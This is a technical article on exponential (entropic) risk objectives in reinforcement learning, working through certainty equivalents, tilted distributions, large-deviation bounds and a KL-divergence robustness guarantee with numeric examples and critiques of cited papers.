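# How an exponential objective changes a reinforcement learning agent's returns, robustness and need for samples

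## Returns, policies and the exponential objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The training algorithm usually looks for the way of acting with the highest average reward. An exponential objective replaces this average with a quantity that also depends on how widely the rewards spread around it. A number called the risk parameter, β, sets whether spread counts for or against a way of acting. The idea predates modern reinforcement learning and comes from the economics of gambling and insurance.

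### Episodes and returns

The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In Cart-Pole, a common test problem, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole hinged to it upright. The state consists of the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, the actions are a push to the left or right, and the reward is one point for every step that the pole stays up. The agent normally does not know P and has to learn from experience.

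A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Nowadays a neural network with adjustable parameters θ usually computes these probabilities. An episode τ is one run from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

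The return is random even under a fixed policy, because the starting state, the policy's actions and the transitions are all drawn at random. The probability ρ(τ) of an episode τ is the product of the probabilities of these draws. Summing ρ(τ) over all episodes with the same return gives the probability of that return, and these probabilities together form the return distribution. Ordinary training compares policies only by the mean of this distribution, E[R].

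Two policies can have the same mean return but different distributions of returns. In their survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) compare two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, while the other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, yet most people choose the certain 50. If two policies had these return distributions, maximizing the mean would not favor either one. The difference could be decisive for someone running the agent if, for example, a return of 0 meant a broken machine.

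### REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient

Training needs a rule that turns returns into better policies. The simplest one comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who called it REINFORCE. (The name is an acronym for the form of the update, beginning "REward Increment".) The agent plays an episode, and the algorithm then makes the actions it took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed:

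θ ← θ + α R Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of action aₜ fastest. If every return is positive, every update term favours the action taken. But actions followed by large returns get larger increases, and since the probabilities in a state must sum to one, these actions become more likely at the expense of the others.

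The rule climbs the average return, and the reason takes two lines of calculus. The mean is Σ ρ(τ)R(τ) over all episodes, and ∇ρ(τ) = ρ(τ) ∇ log ρ(τ), so

∇E[R] = E[R(τ) ∇ log ρ(τ)].

The logarithm turns the product ρ(τ) into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own episodes without a model of the environment. Williams proved that with one constant step size α, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward.

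An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so practitioners commonly replace R at step t with the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. They also commonly subtract a baseline, a reference level that does not depend on the action taken. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates less noisy.

On average, the rule favors neither lottery because their means are equal. Suppose a policy picks the risky lottery with probability p and the certain one otherwise. The gradient of the average return with respect to p is proportional to 50 − 50, which is zero. Individual updates are still far from zero. Each certain 50 lowers p a little, and each rare 1000 raises it a lot. These changes cancel on average, so p drifts randomly. Training can consistently favor one lottery only if the objective changes.

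### Exponential utility and the certainty equivalent

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which converts an amount into a number, and they compare gambles by the average of that number. When the curve of u flattens as the amount grows, a sure amount beats a gamble with the same mean. Exponential utility is the function

u(R) = (exp(βR) − 1)/β.

When β is negative, the curve flattens as the return grows, so the agent is risk-averse. When β is positive, the curve steepens, so a chance of a very large return can outweigh a certain moderate one.

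Average utility has no natural unit, which makes it hard to read. The certainty equivalent repairs this: it is the sure amount c whose utility equals the average utility of the gamble. Setting (exp(βc) − 1)/β equal to (E[exp(βR)] − 1)/β and solving for c gives

J_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

This is the exponential objective. It is often called the entropic risk measure, sometimes with a minus sign in front. It is in the same units as the return, so a J_β of 30 means the policy is worth as much as a guaranteed return of 30 to someone with the attitude to risk that β represents. The two lotteries have the following values.

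| β | J_β of the risky lottery | J_β of the certain 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 5.1 | 50 |
| −0.001 | 32.1 | 50 |
| 0 (the mean) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 82.4 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 700.5 | 50 |

The exponential objective can also reverse a ranking based on mean return. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a safe action that has a reward of 0 and a risky one that has a reward of 1. The risky action also has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the risk once and then playing safe yields a return of 1 with probability 0.99 and −89 with probability 0.01. The mean is 0.10, slightly better than the 0 from always playing safe. At β = −1/9, the paper's setting in the notation used here, J_β for taking the risk is −47.59, far below the 0 for always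 playing safe. Almost all of the drop from the mean comes from the 1% outcome.

### The limits of β

When β is close to zero, exp(βR) is close to 1 + βR. The logarithm of its average is then close to βE[R], and dividing by β gives roughly the mean return E[R]. Ordinary training is therefore the limit as β goes to zero.

At the other extreme, as β grows, J_β tends to the largest return the policy can produce. Call this return R_max and its probability p. For positive β, the average of exp(βR) lies between p·exp(βR_max) and exp(βR_max). Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that J_β lies between R_max + (log p)/β and R_max, and the gap between these bounds shrinks to zero as β grows. The same argument with the smallest return shows that J_β tends to the worst return the policy can produce as β goes to minus infinity. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) state all three limits in *Efficient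 Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*.

The risky lottery's objective value is close to these bounds even at modest values of β. At β = 0.01, the lower bound is 1000 + (log 0.05)/0.01, or 700.4, and the exact value is 700.5. As β goes to infinity, the probability p no longer affects the objective, so a best return with odds of one in a million counts as much as a likely one. Intermediate values of β reweight the return distribution by exp(βR), which gives the tilted distribution.

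### Dropping the logarithm

Many algorithms maximise y = (1/β) E[exp(βR)] instead of J_β. Since J_β = (1/β) log(βy), its derivative with respect to y is 1/(βy). This is positive whatever the sign of β, because βy is the average of an exponential, so J_β rises whenever y rises. Both objectives therefore rank policies in the same order and have the same best policy. At β = −0.01, for example, the certain 50 ranks above the risky lottery under both, with y of about −61 against −95 and J_β of 50 against 5.1.

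The objective needs the factor 1/β, or at least its sign, because maximising E[exp(βR)] with a negative β would select the policy with the worst returns.

The practical reason for dropping the logarithm is that it biases estimates made from samples. Averaging exp(βR) over a few episodes gives an unbiased estimate of E[exp(βR)], but the logarithm of that average is a biased estimate of log E[exp(βR)]. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2025) drops the logarithm because having an expectation inside it breaks the assumptions behind the usual step-by-step training of value estimates.

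J_β and (1/β) E[exp(βR)] differ in scale. A policy within one unit of the best on J_β may be much closer to or further from the best on the other form, so any claim that a method comes within a given error of the optimum must specify the form. As β approaches 0, J_β tends to the mean return, whereas (1/β) E[exp(βR)] is roughly 1/β + E[R] and grows without bound. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, use a version with only the sign of the parameter in front. This version tends to 1 or −1, and they warn that setting the parameter to zero does not recover the ordinary problem.

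### Which sign means caution

Below, a negative β makes the objective risk-averse, β = 0 gives the average return, and a positive β makes the objective risk-seeking. Noorani and colleagues and Marthe and colleagues also use this convention, but many others do not. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write the objective as −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γR)], where γ is the risk parameter and positive values are risk-averse. Thoppe and colleagues do the same with θ. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gets the worst case as β goes to plus infinity, while Marthe and colleagues get the best case. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) also treat positive β as risk-averse in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*. They note that the field has no consensus and that their choice follows actuarial practice.

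Papers that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards add another reversal, and their risk labels also need checking. Zhang and colleagues minimise E[exp(γ·cost)] for positive γ and call this risk-seeking. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent must choose between a certain cost of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The certain cost scores e, about 2.7, and the gamble scores (1 + e²)/2, about 4.2. The agent therefore chooses the certain cost, which would ordinarily be called risk-averse. The same calculation can be used to check any paper whose convention is in doubt.

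### Origins, and two claims about learning agents

Constant risk aversion sets exponential utility apart in economics. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) discusses a local measure of risk aversion for utility functions of money, −u″/u′, now known as the Arrow-Pratt coefficient. For exponential utility, this coefficient equals −β at every level of wealth. Someone with this utility who turns down a bet when poor will also turn it down when rich, which economists tend to find unrealistic.

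Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to J_β, so the ranking of policies does not change. With an undiscounted return, the reward an agent has already collected in an episode therefore does not affect what it should do next, and a planner can work backwards from the end one step at a time, much as it can when maximizing the average return.

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised the certainty equivalent of the reward from an MDP under constant risk sensitivity. They gave one procedure for processes of finite length and another for processes that run for ever. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz say this work is generally considered the first in the field and the source of the term "risk-sensitive". Howard and Matheson assumed that the transition probabilities were known, so nothing had to be learned. Control theorists later linked the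 objective to designing controllers that tolerate errors in their models.

Current interest in training agents this way rests largely on two claims, and Noorani and colleagues make both in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*. The first is that exponential criteria make agents more robust to "perturbations in the model parameters and the environment". For instance, an agent trained on a pole of one length should still balance shorter or longer poles. The second is that the criteria improve sample efficiency, so the agent needs fewer episodes to reach a good policy. Noorani and colleagues support both claims with mathematical analysis and simulations of Cart-Pole and two other control problems.

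Claims about robustness and sample efficiency need different evidence. Robustness concerns a finished policy's returns in an environment that differs from the training environment, while sample efficiency concerns how much experience was needed to train the policy. An agent could learn quickly and still fail when the pole's length changed. Both results also depend on the sign of β. Noorani and colleagues saw the most robust behaviour with negative values, but they report faster learning with positive ones too.

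## What the objective does to the distribution of returns

For a small risk parameter β, the exponential objective J_β is close to the mean return plus a correction for the variance. With a larger β, the objective depends on the whole shape of the return distribution, and a negative β gives the lowest returns the most weight. Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while policy B always returns 8. A has the higher mean, 9 against 8, so ordinary training favours A.

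### Mean, variance and the terms after them

The logarithm of E[exp(βR)] has a power series in β, and statisticians call its coefficients cumulants. Dividing the series by β gives

J_β = E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] + (β²/6) κ₃ + (β³/24) κ₄ + …

The third cumulant, κ₃, is the average of (R − E[R])³. It is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low returns and positive when it has a long tail of high returns. The fourth, κ₄, is the average of (R − E[R])⁴ minus three times the squared variance, and it is large when extreme returns are more common than in a normal distribution.

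A negative β subtracts variance from the mean and a positive β adds it, which gives another quick check on a paper's sign convention. Noorani's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* (2023), labels positive β risk-averse next to the definition of the objective and risk-seeking a few pages later. The expansion in the same chapter shows that risk-seeking is correct.

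Policy A has mean 9, variance 9 and κ₃ = −72. At β = −0.2 the first two terms give 9 − 0.9 = 8.1, slightly more than B's 8. The third term takes off another 0.48 and the fourth another 0.14. The exact value is

J_β(A) = −5 log(0.9 exp(−2) + 0.1) = 7.53,

so B is the better policy under the exponential objective, and the mean-variance formula picks the wrong one. The exact ranking switches from A to B near β = −0.151. The formula switches only at −0.222, and between these two values it disagrees with the objective it is supposed to approximate.

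The disagreement comes from the skew of A's distribution. A policy C that returns 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 otherwise has the same mean and variance as A, so the formula also gives 8.1 for C. But C's rare outcome is a high return instead of a failure, and its exact value at β = −0.2 is 8.45. With a negative β, a rare loss lowers the objective more than an equally rare gain of the same size raises it.

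Marthe and colleagues note that the two-term formula is exact for a normal distribution, whose cumulants after the variance are all zero. The only other case is the trivial one of a deterministic return. For other distributions, the formula is accurate only when β is small compared with the spread of the returns. A rough check is to divide the third term by the second, which gives βκ₃/(3 Var[R]). For policy A, this ratio is 0.53 at β = −0.2, which is too large to ignore, and 0.13 at β = −0.05, where the formula gives 8.78 and the exact value is 8.74. Adding more terms does not always help, because the series for A converges only when β is between about −0.38 and 0.38.

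When β is far from zero, the formula can also produce absurd values. At β = 1 it gives A a value of 13.5, although A never returns more than 10. At β = −2.5 it gives A a value of −2.25, below that of a policy that always returns 0, although A never returns less than 0. J_β cannot produce such a ranking because exp(βR)/β rises with R for either sign of β. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz add that the exponential form is mathematically easier to handle than the variance, so there is little reason to optimise the approximation instead.

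At a fixed β, the mean-variance formula does not become more accurate in long episodes, even though the sum of many independent rewards is nearly normal. The cumulants of independent rewards add up, so an episode made of 100 independent plays of A has an exact value of 753 and a mean-variance value of 810, the same relative error as for one play. The average of exp(βR) depends heavily on returns far out in the tail, where the normal approximation is worst. Longer episodes make the formula more accurate only if β shrinks as they lengthen.

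### Tilting

There is a more direct way to see what the exponential does. Multiply the probability p(r) of each return r by exp(βr), then rescale the results so that they sum to one:

q(r) = p(r) exp(βr) / E[exp(βR)].

This is the tilted distribution. Actuaries call the operation the Esscher transform, after F. Esscher, who introduced it in 1932. For policy A at β = −0.2, the failure keeps a weight of 0.1 × exp(0) = 0.1, while the success drops to 0.9 × exp(−2) = 0.122. The total is 0.222, so the objective in effect treats a 10% chance of failure as if it were 0.1 / 0.222, or about 45%.

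| β | J_β of A | Mean-variance value of A | Tilted probability that A fails | Better policy under J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.30 | 4.50 | 99.96% | B |
| −0.5 | 4.49 | 6.75 | 94.3% | B |
| −0.2 | 7.53 | 8.10 | 45.1% | B |
| −0.1 | 8.41 | 8.55 | 23.2% | A |
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 10.0% | A |
| 0.2 | 9.55 | 9.90 | 1.5% | A |

J_β is not simply the mean of the tilted distribution. At β = −0.2 the tilted mean of A is 5.49, well below 7.53. The two quantities are linked by calculus: the derivative of βJ_β with respect to β is the tilted mean, so J_β is the average of the tilted means for all parameters between 0 and β. As the parameter goes from 0 to −0.2, A's tilted mean falls from 9 to 5.49, and its average along the way is 7.53. (A KL divergence accounts for the gap between 7.53 and 5.49, and the robustness guarantee starts from that fact.)

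The same relation explains the factor of one half in front of the variance. Tilting a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² by β moves its mean to μ + βσ² and leaves its variance unchanged. Averaging the tilted mean over all tilts from 0 to β gives μ + βσ²/2.

Tilting is also useful outside reinforcement learning. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and Sanjabi, 2021) applies it to the losses of individual training examples. The sign of the parameter determines whether outliers gain or lose influence on the fitted model. The training data in that setting don't depend on the model being fitted, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, which makes it easier to confuse the tilted distribution with the distribution of returns the agent actually gets.

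### The actual returns change only with the policy

The tilted distribution is only a weighting inside the objective. At β = −0.2, policy A still fails in 10% of episodes. The actual distribution of returns changes only if training produces a different policy.

With A and B, the agent's returns change only at β = −0.151. As β falls from 0 to −0.151, the tilted probability that A fails rises from 10% to 33%, but A remains the better policy, so the returns stay the same. Below −0.151, B is better, so the agent never fails and its mean return falls from 9 to 8. Making β still more negative has no further effect on the returns. Mixing the two policies does not smooth out the jump. If the agent plays A with probability p and B otherwise, E[exp(βR)] is linear in p, so the best p is 0 or 1 except at the switching point.

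The agent usually cannot act in a way that produces the tilted distribution. The tilt reweights whole episodes, whose probabilities depend on the environment's transitions as well as the agent's actions. If A fails because a machine part breaks at random in 10% of episodes, the agent cannot choose actions within A that make the part break in 45% of them, or in only 1.5%.

Marthe and colleagues proved that the step-like pattern occurs whenever the numbers of states, actions and time steps are finite. As β varies, the optimal policy changes only at a finite number of breakpoints. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, then with probability 1 each breakpoint changes the action in only one state at one time step. In their main test problem, a shop decides ten times in a row how much stock to order while demand varies at random. They found 20 different optimal policies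 for β between zero and a negative lower limit. In a problem of this size, a more negative β can therefore make the agent more cautious through a series of small changes.

Their analysis also gives a range of β around zero in which the best action cannot change. For a single decision where the best action beats the next best by Δ in mean return, and the largest and smallest possible returns differ by W, that range is from −8Δ/W² to 8Δ/W². For A and B, Δ is 1 and W is 10, so A must remain the better choice down to at least β = −0.08. The actual switch, at −0.151, is almost twice as far from zero. A user who sees no effect from a small β may not have reached a breakpoint.

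### When the optimum does not move

Some problems have no breakpoint. Suppose one policy is certain to attain R_max, the highest return any policy can produce. Its J_β equals R_max for every β, and no policy can do better because a certainty equivalent never exceeds the largest possible return. The policy is therefore optimal whether β is negative, zero or positive, so the exponential objective does not change the optimum.

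In Cart-Pole, a common test problem, simulators usually end an episode after a fixed number of steps, so a policy that always keeps the pole up until then attains the maximum return. Any policy with the same J_β must also be certain to attain that maximum. For example, a controller that holds the pole almost still and one that swings it widely without ever dropping it have the same J_β for every β, even if only the first would cope with a longer pole.

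If an agent trained with a negative β does cope better with a longer pole in such a case, the explanation has to lie in the training, because the optimum of the objective cannot explain it. Perhaps the updates led to one perfect policy instead of another, or training stopped before the agent reached any of them. These effects are real and may be useful, but they depend on the algorithm, the learning rate and the length of training.

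The condition extends to problems whose highest return varies with the starting state. If the transitions are deterministic and only the starting state is random, some policy takes the best possible route from every start. E[exp(βR)] is then an average over starting states, and this policy has the best value in each of them, so it is optimal for every β. (A neural network that is too small to represent the policy may still have to favour some starting states over others, and there β can matter.)

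More generally, a policy is optimal for every β if it is at least as likely as every other policy to exceed each possible level of return. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because A is more likely to return more than 8, but only B is certain to return at least 8. When policies conflict in this way, which one is optimal can depend on β.

### Low returns in long episodes

A result from probability theory gives a negative β a more concrete meaning. Let x be a level of return that the user wants to stay above. When R is at or below x and β is negative, exp(β(R − x)) is at least 1. Its average therefore cannot be smaller than the probability of such a return:

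P(R ≤ x) ≤ E[exp(β(R − x))] = exp(β(J_β − x)).

By the Chernoff bound, for a fixed negative β, a policy with a higher J_β has a smaller upper bound on its probability of a low return. The bound can be loose. For a single play of A and x = 5, the tightest bound is 0.6, at β of about −0.22, whereas the true probability is 0.1.

The Chernoff bound is more informative when an episode is long. Let an episode consist of T independent plays of A. The average return per play is 5 or less only if at least half the plays fail, and the bound on the probability of this is 0.6ᵀ. For 10 plays, the bound is 0.0060 and the true probability is 0.0016. For 100 plays, the bound is 6.5 × 10⁻²³ and the true probability is 5.8 × 10⁻²⁴. The bound for 100 plays is 11 times too high, but it shrinks at nearly the same rate as the true probability P. The decay rate of P, −log P divided by T, is 0.64 for 10 plays and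 0.53 for 100, and it approaches the bound's rate of 0.51 as T grows.

Large deviation theory is the study of such decay rates. Rewards in a Markov decision process are usually not independent, but the Gärtner–Ellis theorem covers many dependent sequences too. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states the theorem for cases where log E[exp(βR)]/T tends to a limit as T grows and this limit is, roughly, a smooth function of β. The limit then determines the decay rate.

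Noorani and Baras (2022), in *Embracing Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to the exponential objective, and Noorani states the theorem with a proof. For every negative β there is supposed to be a threshold ψ such that, in the limit of long episodes, the policy with the highest J_β also has the lowest probability of a return below ψ, and that probability decays fastest. For positive β, the optimal policy is instead the one whose probability of exceeding a threshold decays most slowly. Noorani and colleagues cite the theorem to support their claim that exponential criteria make agents more robust.

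### How far the result goes

Choosing β also sets the threshold. With independent plays, the threshold per play for a given β is the tilted mean, which for policy A is 7.68 at β = −0.1 and 5.49 at β = −0.2. An agent trained with β = −0.2 therefore has no special protection against returns below 7, or below 2. Someone with a particular limit in mind has to find the β that matches it.

The proof also has a gap. It derives the threshold from the return distribution of a single policy, so different policies have different thresholds at the same β. At β = −0.1, the threshold is 7.68 for A and 8 for B. A has the higher J_β (8.41 against 8), but its average can fall below 7.68 and B's cannot, so A is not the safer policy at its own threshold. In this example, A is safer at another threshold, such as 8.5, because B's average is always below it.

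The theorem needs further conditions, because when there is a third policy, the one with the highest J_β may not be the safest at any threshold. Let policy D return 10 with probability 0.9995 and −50 otherwise in each play. At β = −0.14, J_β is 8.10 for A, 8 for B and 1.64 for D, so A is optimal. At thresholds up to 8, B never falls below the threshold, because it never averages less than 8. At thresholds above 8 and up to 10, D is less likely than A to fall below once episodes are long enough. At thresholds above 10, all three policies always fall below.

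*Asymptotics of the probability minimizing a "down-side" risk* (2010) considers an investor who wants to minimise the probability that wealth grows more slowly than a target rate. Over a long horizon, this problem is linked to maximising an exponential objective. *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* (Pham, 2014) gives the conditions for a general version of this result. For each negative risk parameter θ, let Λ(θ) be the lowest long-run value of log E[exp(θL)]/T that any strategy can achieve, where L is the logarithm of wealth after time T. Λ must be differentiable for all negative θ, and an optimal strategy must exist for each θ. The strategy that is optimal at θ then minimises the probability that wealth grows more slowly than the rate Λ′(θ), the derivative of Λ at θ.

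Pham also assumes that the investor can blend any two strategies by dividing the money between them, which makes Λ convex. An agent that must choose among A, B and D cannot blend them, and its Λ has a kink wherever the best policy switches. Such kinks generally occur at the breakpoints that Marthe and colleagues found. The theorem for investors therefore does not carry over directly to an agent with a finite set of actions.

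The theorem also requires a return that keeps growing with the length of the episode, and discounting prevents this. With a discount factor below 1, late rewards add almost nothing to the return, so it levels off. The probability of a low return then levels off too, usually above zero, which leaves no decay rate to improve. Noorani and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 in their Cart-Pole experiments, so a reward received after 500 steps keeps less than 1% of its weight.

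Even without discounting, the probability of a very low average reward need not decay as the episode gets longer. It stays near 1% if the agent takes the risky action from Thoppe and colleagues' example once. The limit of log E[exp(βR)]/T then has a kink at β = 0, so the smoothness condition fails. The large-deviation result therefore does not cover irreversible accidents, which are among the main reasons for wanting a risk-averse agent. The objective still penalises such accidents, and the Chernoff bound still applies because it holds for episodes of any length.

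### A test with short episodes

Marthe and colleagues measured how well the exponential objective controls low returns in their ten-step stock problem. They knew all the transition probabilities, so they could compute each policy's return distribution without running episodes. They set thresholds at 25%, 33% and 50% of the highest achievable mean return and compared five ways of choosing a policy. The first maximised the mean return. The second chose the policy and β with the lowest Chernoff bound on the probability of a return at or below the threshold. The third computed the true probability for all 20 exponential-optimal policies and kept the policy with the lowest. The fourth applied the threshold criterion at every step instead of once to the total return. The fifth minimised the true probability directly, using a policy that also tracks the reward collected so far.

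| Policy | Low returns per 100,000 episodes, threshold 25% | Threshold 33% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold criterion applied at every step | 154 | 837 | 100,000 |
| Highest mean return | 11.1 | 42.4 | 573 |
| Lowest Chernoff bound | 2.3 | 11.8 | 328 |
| Best of the exponential-optimal policies | 1.3 | 8.4 | 326 |
| True optimum for the threshold | 0.06 | 0.8 | 79 |

The best exponential-optimal policy made low returns about nine times rarer than the mean-maximising policy did at the 25% threshold, and a little less than twice as rare at the 50% threshold. This is direct evidence that a negative β can make low returns rarer even when episodes are short. Low returns were still 20 times as common under this policy as under the true optimum at the lowest threshold, and four times as common at the highest. The step-by-step method did worse than maximising the mean at all three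 thresholds, and its policy fell short of the 50% threshold every time.

The gap comes from the constant risk aversion of exponential utility, which makes the optimal order under it depend only on the current stock and the time left. When the aim is to stay above a fixed total, the profit so far also matters, because a shop safely past the threshold can order differently from one just short of it. Profits in this problem vary a lot from step to step, so two shops with the same stock can be at very different distances from the threshold. Marthe and colleagues report that the gap can become insignificant in problems where rewards are scarce and the agent mainly has to reach a goal.

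## Deriving a robustness guarantee

For policy A at β = −0.2, the gap of 2.04 between J_β and the tilted mean equals a KL divergence divided by |β|. Deriving this equality also gives a guarantee for environments that differ from the training environment. If the test episodes are close enough to the training episodes in KL divergence, their mean return cannot fall more than a known amount below J_β.

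### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions q and p over episodes, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log(q(τ)/p(τ)),

where the sum runs over all episodes that q can produce. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. If q gives any weight to an episode that p rules out, the divergence is infinite.

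Let p be the training environment and q the test environment. Policy A fails in 10% of training episodes. If it fails in 25.7% of test episodes, the divergence is 0.10. If it never fails in the test environment, the divergence is log(1/0.9), or 0.105, so a serious deterioration and an improvement can have nearly the same divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If the last two failure rates are swapped, so that a policy never fails in training but fails in 10% of test episodes, the divergence is infinite.

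### The duality

Let q* be the tilted distribution, p(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / E[exp(βR)]. The logarithm of E[exp(βR)] is βJ_β, so log(q*/p) = β(R − J_β). For any other distribution q with a finite divergence from p, it follows that

D(q‖q*) = D(q‖p) − β(E_q[R] − J_β),

where E_q[R] is the mean return under q. For negative β, solving for J_β gives

J_β = E_q[R] + D(q‖p)/|β| − D(q‖q*)/|β|.

The divergence D(q‖q*) is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the tilted distribution. Hence

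J_β = min over q of { E_q[R] + D(q‖p)/|β| }.

This is the duality between the exponential objective and KL divergence, which Noorani and colleagues take from earlier work on risk measures. It turns the objective into a game against an opponent who wants a low return. The opponent may replace the training distribution with any other, but incurs a penalty for the change. The more negative β is, the smaller the penalty for a given change. For policy A at β = −0.2, the opponent has the following options, among others.

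| Probability that A fails under q | Mean return | KL divergence divided by 0.2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 30% | 7.00 | 0.77 | 7.77 |
| 45.1% | 5.49 | 2.04 | 7.53 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 11.51 | 11.51 |

The sum is lowest at the tilted distribution, where it equals J_β. Making A fail every time would reduce the mean return to 0, but the penalty would be larger than that reduction.

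For positive β, the same algebra instead gives J_β as the maximum over q of E_q[R] − D(q‖p)/β. The opponent becomes a helper who makes high-return episodes more likely, subject to the penalty D(q‖p)/β.

### A floor under the mean return

Now run the same policy in a changed environment, and let p̂ be the distribution of its episodes there. J_β is the minimum over all distributions, so it cannot exceed the value at p̂. If D(p̂‖p) is at most ε, then

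E_p̂[R] ≥ J_β − ε/|β|.

Every term on the right except ε comes from the training environment. For policy A with β = −0.2 and ε = 0.1, the floor is 7.53 − 0.5 = 7.03. The worst change of size ε makes A fail in 25.7% of episodes, which gives a true mean of 7.43. The floor is 0.4 below this because −0.2 is not the best β for this ε. At β = −0.113, the floor rises to 7.43.

The divergence ε depends on both the policy and the environment. Suppose policy A relies on a machine that breaks more often in the test environment, while policy B never uses the machine. The same change might then produce a divergence of 0.1 for A but zero for B. Two policies' floors at the same ε may therefore correspond to different changes in the environment.

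### From the mean to the tail

A lower bound on the mean return still allows some very bad episodes. Noorani and colleagues instead define robustness by the probability of a bad episode. They call a policy (ξ, δ, ε)-robust if its return exceeds ξ with probability at least 1 − δ in every test environment where D(p̂‖p) is at most ε. ξ is the lowest acceptable return, δ is the tolerated probability of not exceeding it, and ε is the maximum size of the change.

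To get from the floor to this definition, let R_max be an upper limit on the return. The shortfall R_max − R is never negative, and it is at least R_max − ξ whenever R is at or below ξ. The average shortfall is therefore at least (R_max − ξ) times the probability of such a return. Dividing by R_max − ξ and replacing the mean return with its floor gives

P(R ≤ ξ) ≤ (R_max − J_β + ε/|β|) / (R_max − ξ).

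For policy A with R_max = 10, ε = 0.1 and ξ = 2, the bound is (10 − 7.53 + 0.5)/8 = 0.37, while the true worst case is 0.257. Part of the gap comes from the choice of β, since the bound falls to 0.32 at β = −0.113. The rest arises because the derivation allows for failures that return exactly 2, whereas A's failures return 0 and pull the mean down further. The bound reaches 1 and becomes useless when ξ rises to the floor of 7.03.

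Someone who knows how often a finished policy fails in training can get the exact worst case without J_β. Sorting episodes into failures and successes cannot increase the KL divergence. The failure probability f in the test environment must therefore satisfy

f log(f/0.1) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/0.9) ≤ ε,

and for ε = 0.1 the largest solution is 0.257. The exponential objective is more useful during training, when the algorithm needs a quantity to maximise.

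Even when calculated exactly, the guarantee is weak for rare failures. If a policy fails once in a million training episodes, a change with ε = 0.1 can raise its failure rate to about 1.2%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a small ε still permits an enormous relative increase in the probability of a very rare event. *Robust bounds on risk sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (2015) extends the duality to Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. Some of these measures penalise such increases much more heavily, and the extension gives tight bounds on the probabilities of rare events.

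### The formula for the threshold

A user may prefer to fix δ and ask which return the policy will exceed with probability 1 − δ. Setting the tail bound equal to δ and solving for ξ gives

ξ = R_max − (R_max − J_β + ε/|β|)/δ.

For policy A with β = −0.2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is 10 − 2.97/0.5 = 4.06, so A returns more than 4.06 in at least half of the test episodes. For δ below 0.297, the threshold is negative. A never returns less than 0, so in this example the method gives no useful guarantee above about 70% confidence.

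Noorani and colleagues print a different formula,

ξ = R_max − (R_max/δ)(1 − J_β + ε/(βR_max)),

which has two slips. J_β should be divided by R_max, and β should be |β|. With the numbers above, the printed formula gives a threshold of 141.6 for a policy that never returns more than 10. Noorani's dissertation contains the same formula. The tail bound itself is correct in both works.

### Any policy, but only negative β

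Noorani and colleagues state the tail bound for the policy with the highest J_β, but their proof doesn't use this condition. The duality holds for every policy, so the bound does too. For example, it holds for policy A, even though B has the higher J_β at β = −0.2. An agent that maximised its mean return therefore also has a guarantee, based on its own J_β.

Training on the exponential objective improves the guarantee only if it finds a policy with a higher J_β. For B, J_β is 8 and the tail bound is 0.31, compared with 0.37 for A. Showing that exponential training made an agent more robust in this sense requires comparing its J_β with that of an ordinarily trained agent, because the theorem alone does not establish a difference.

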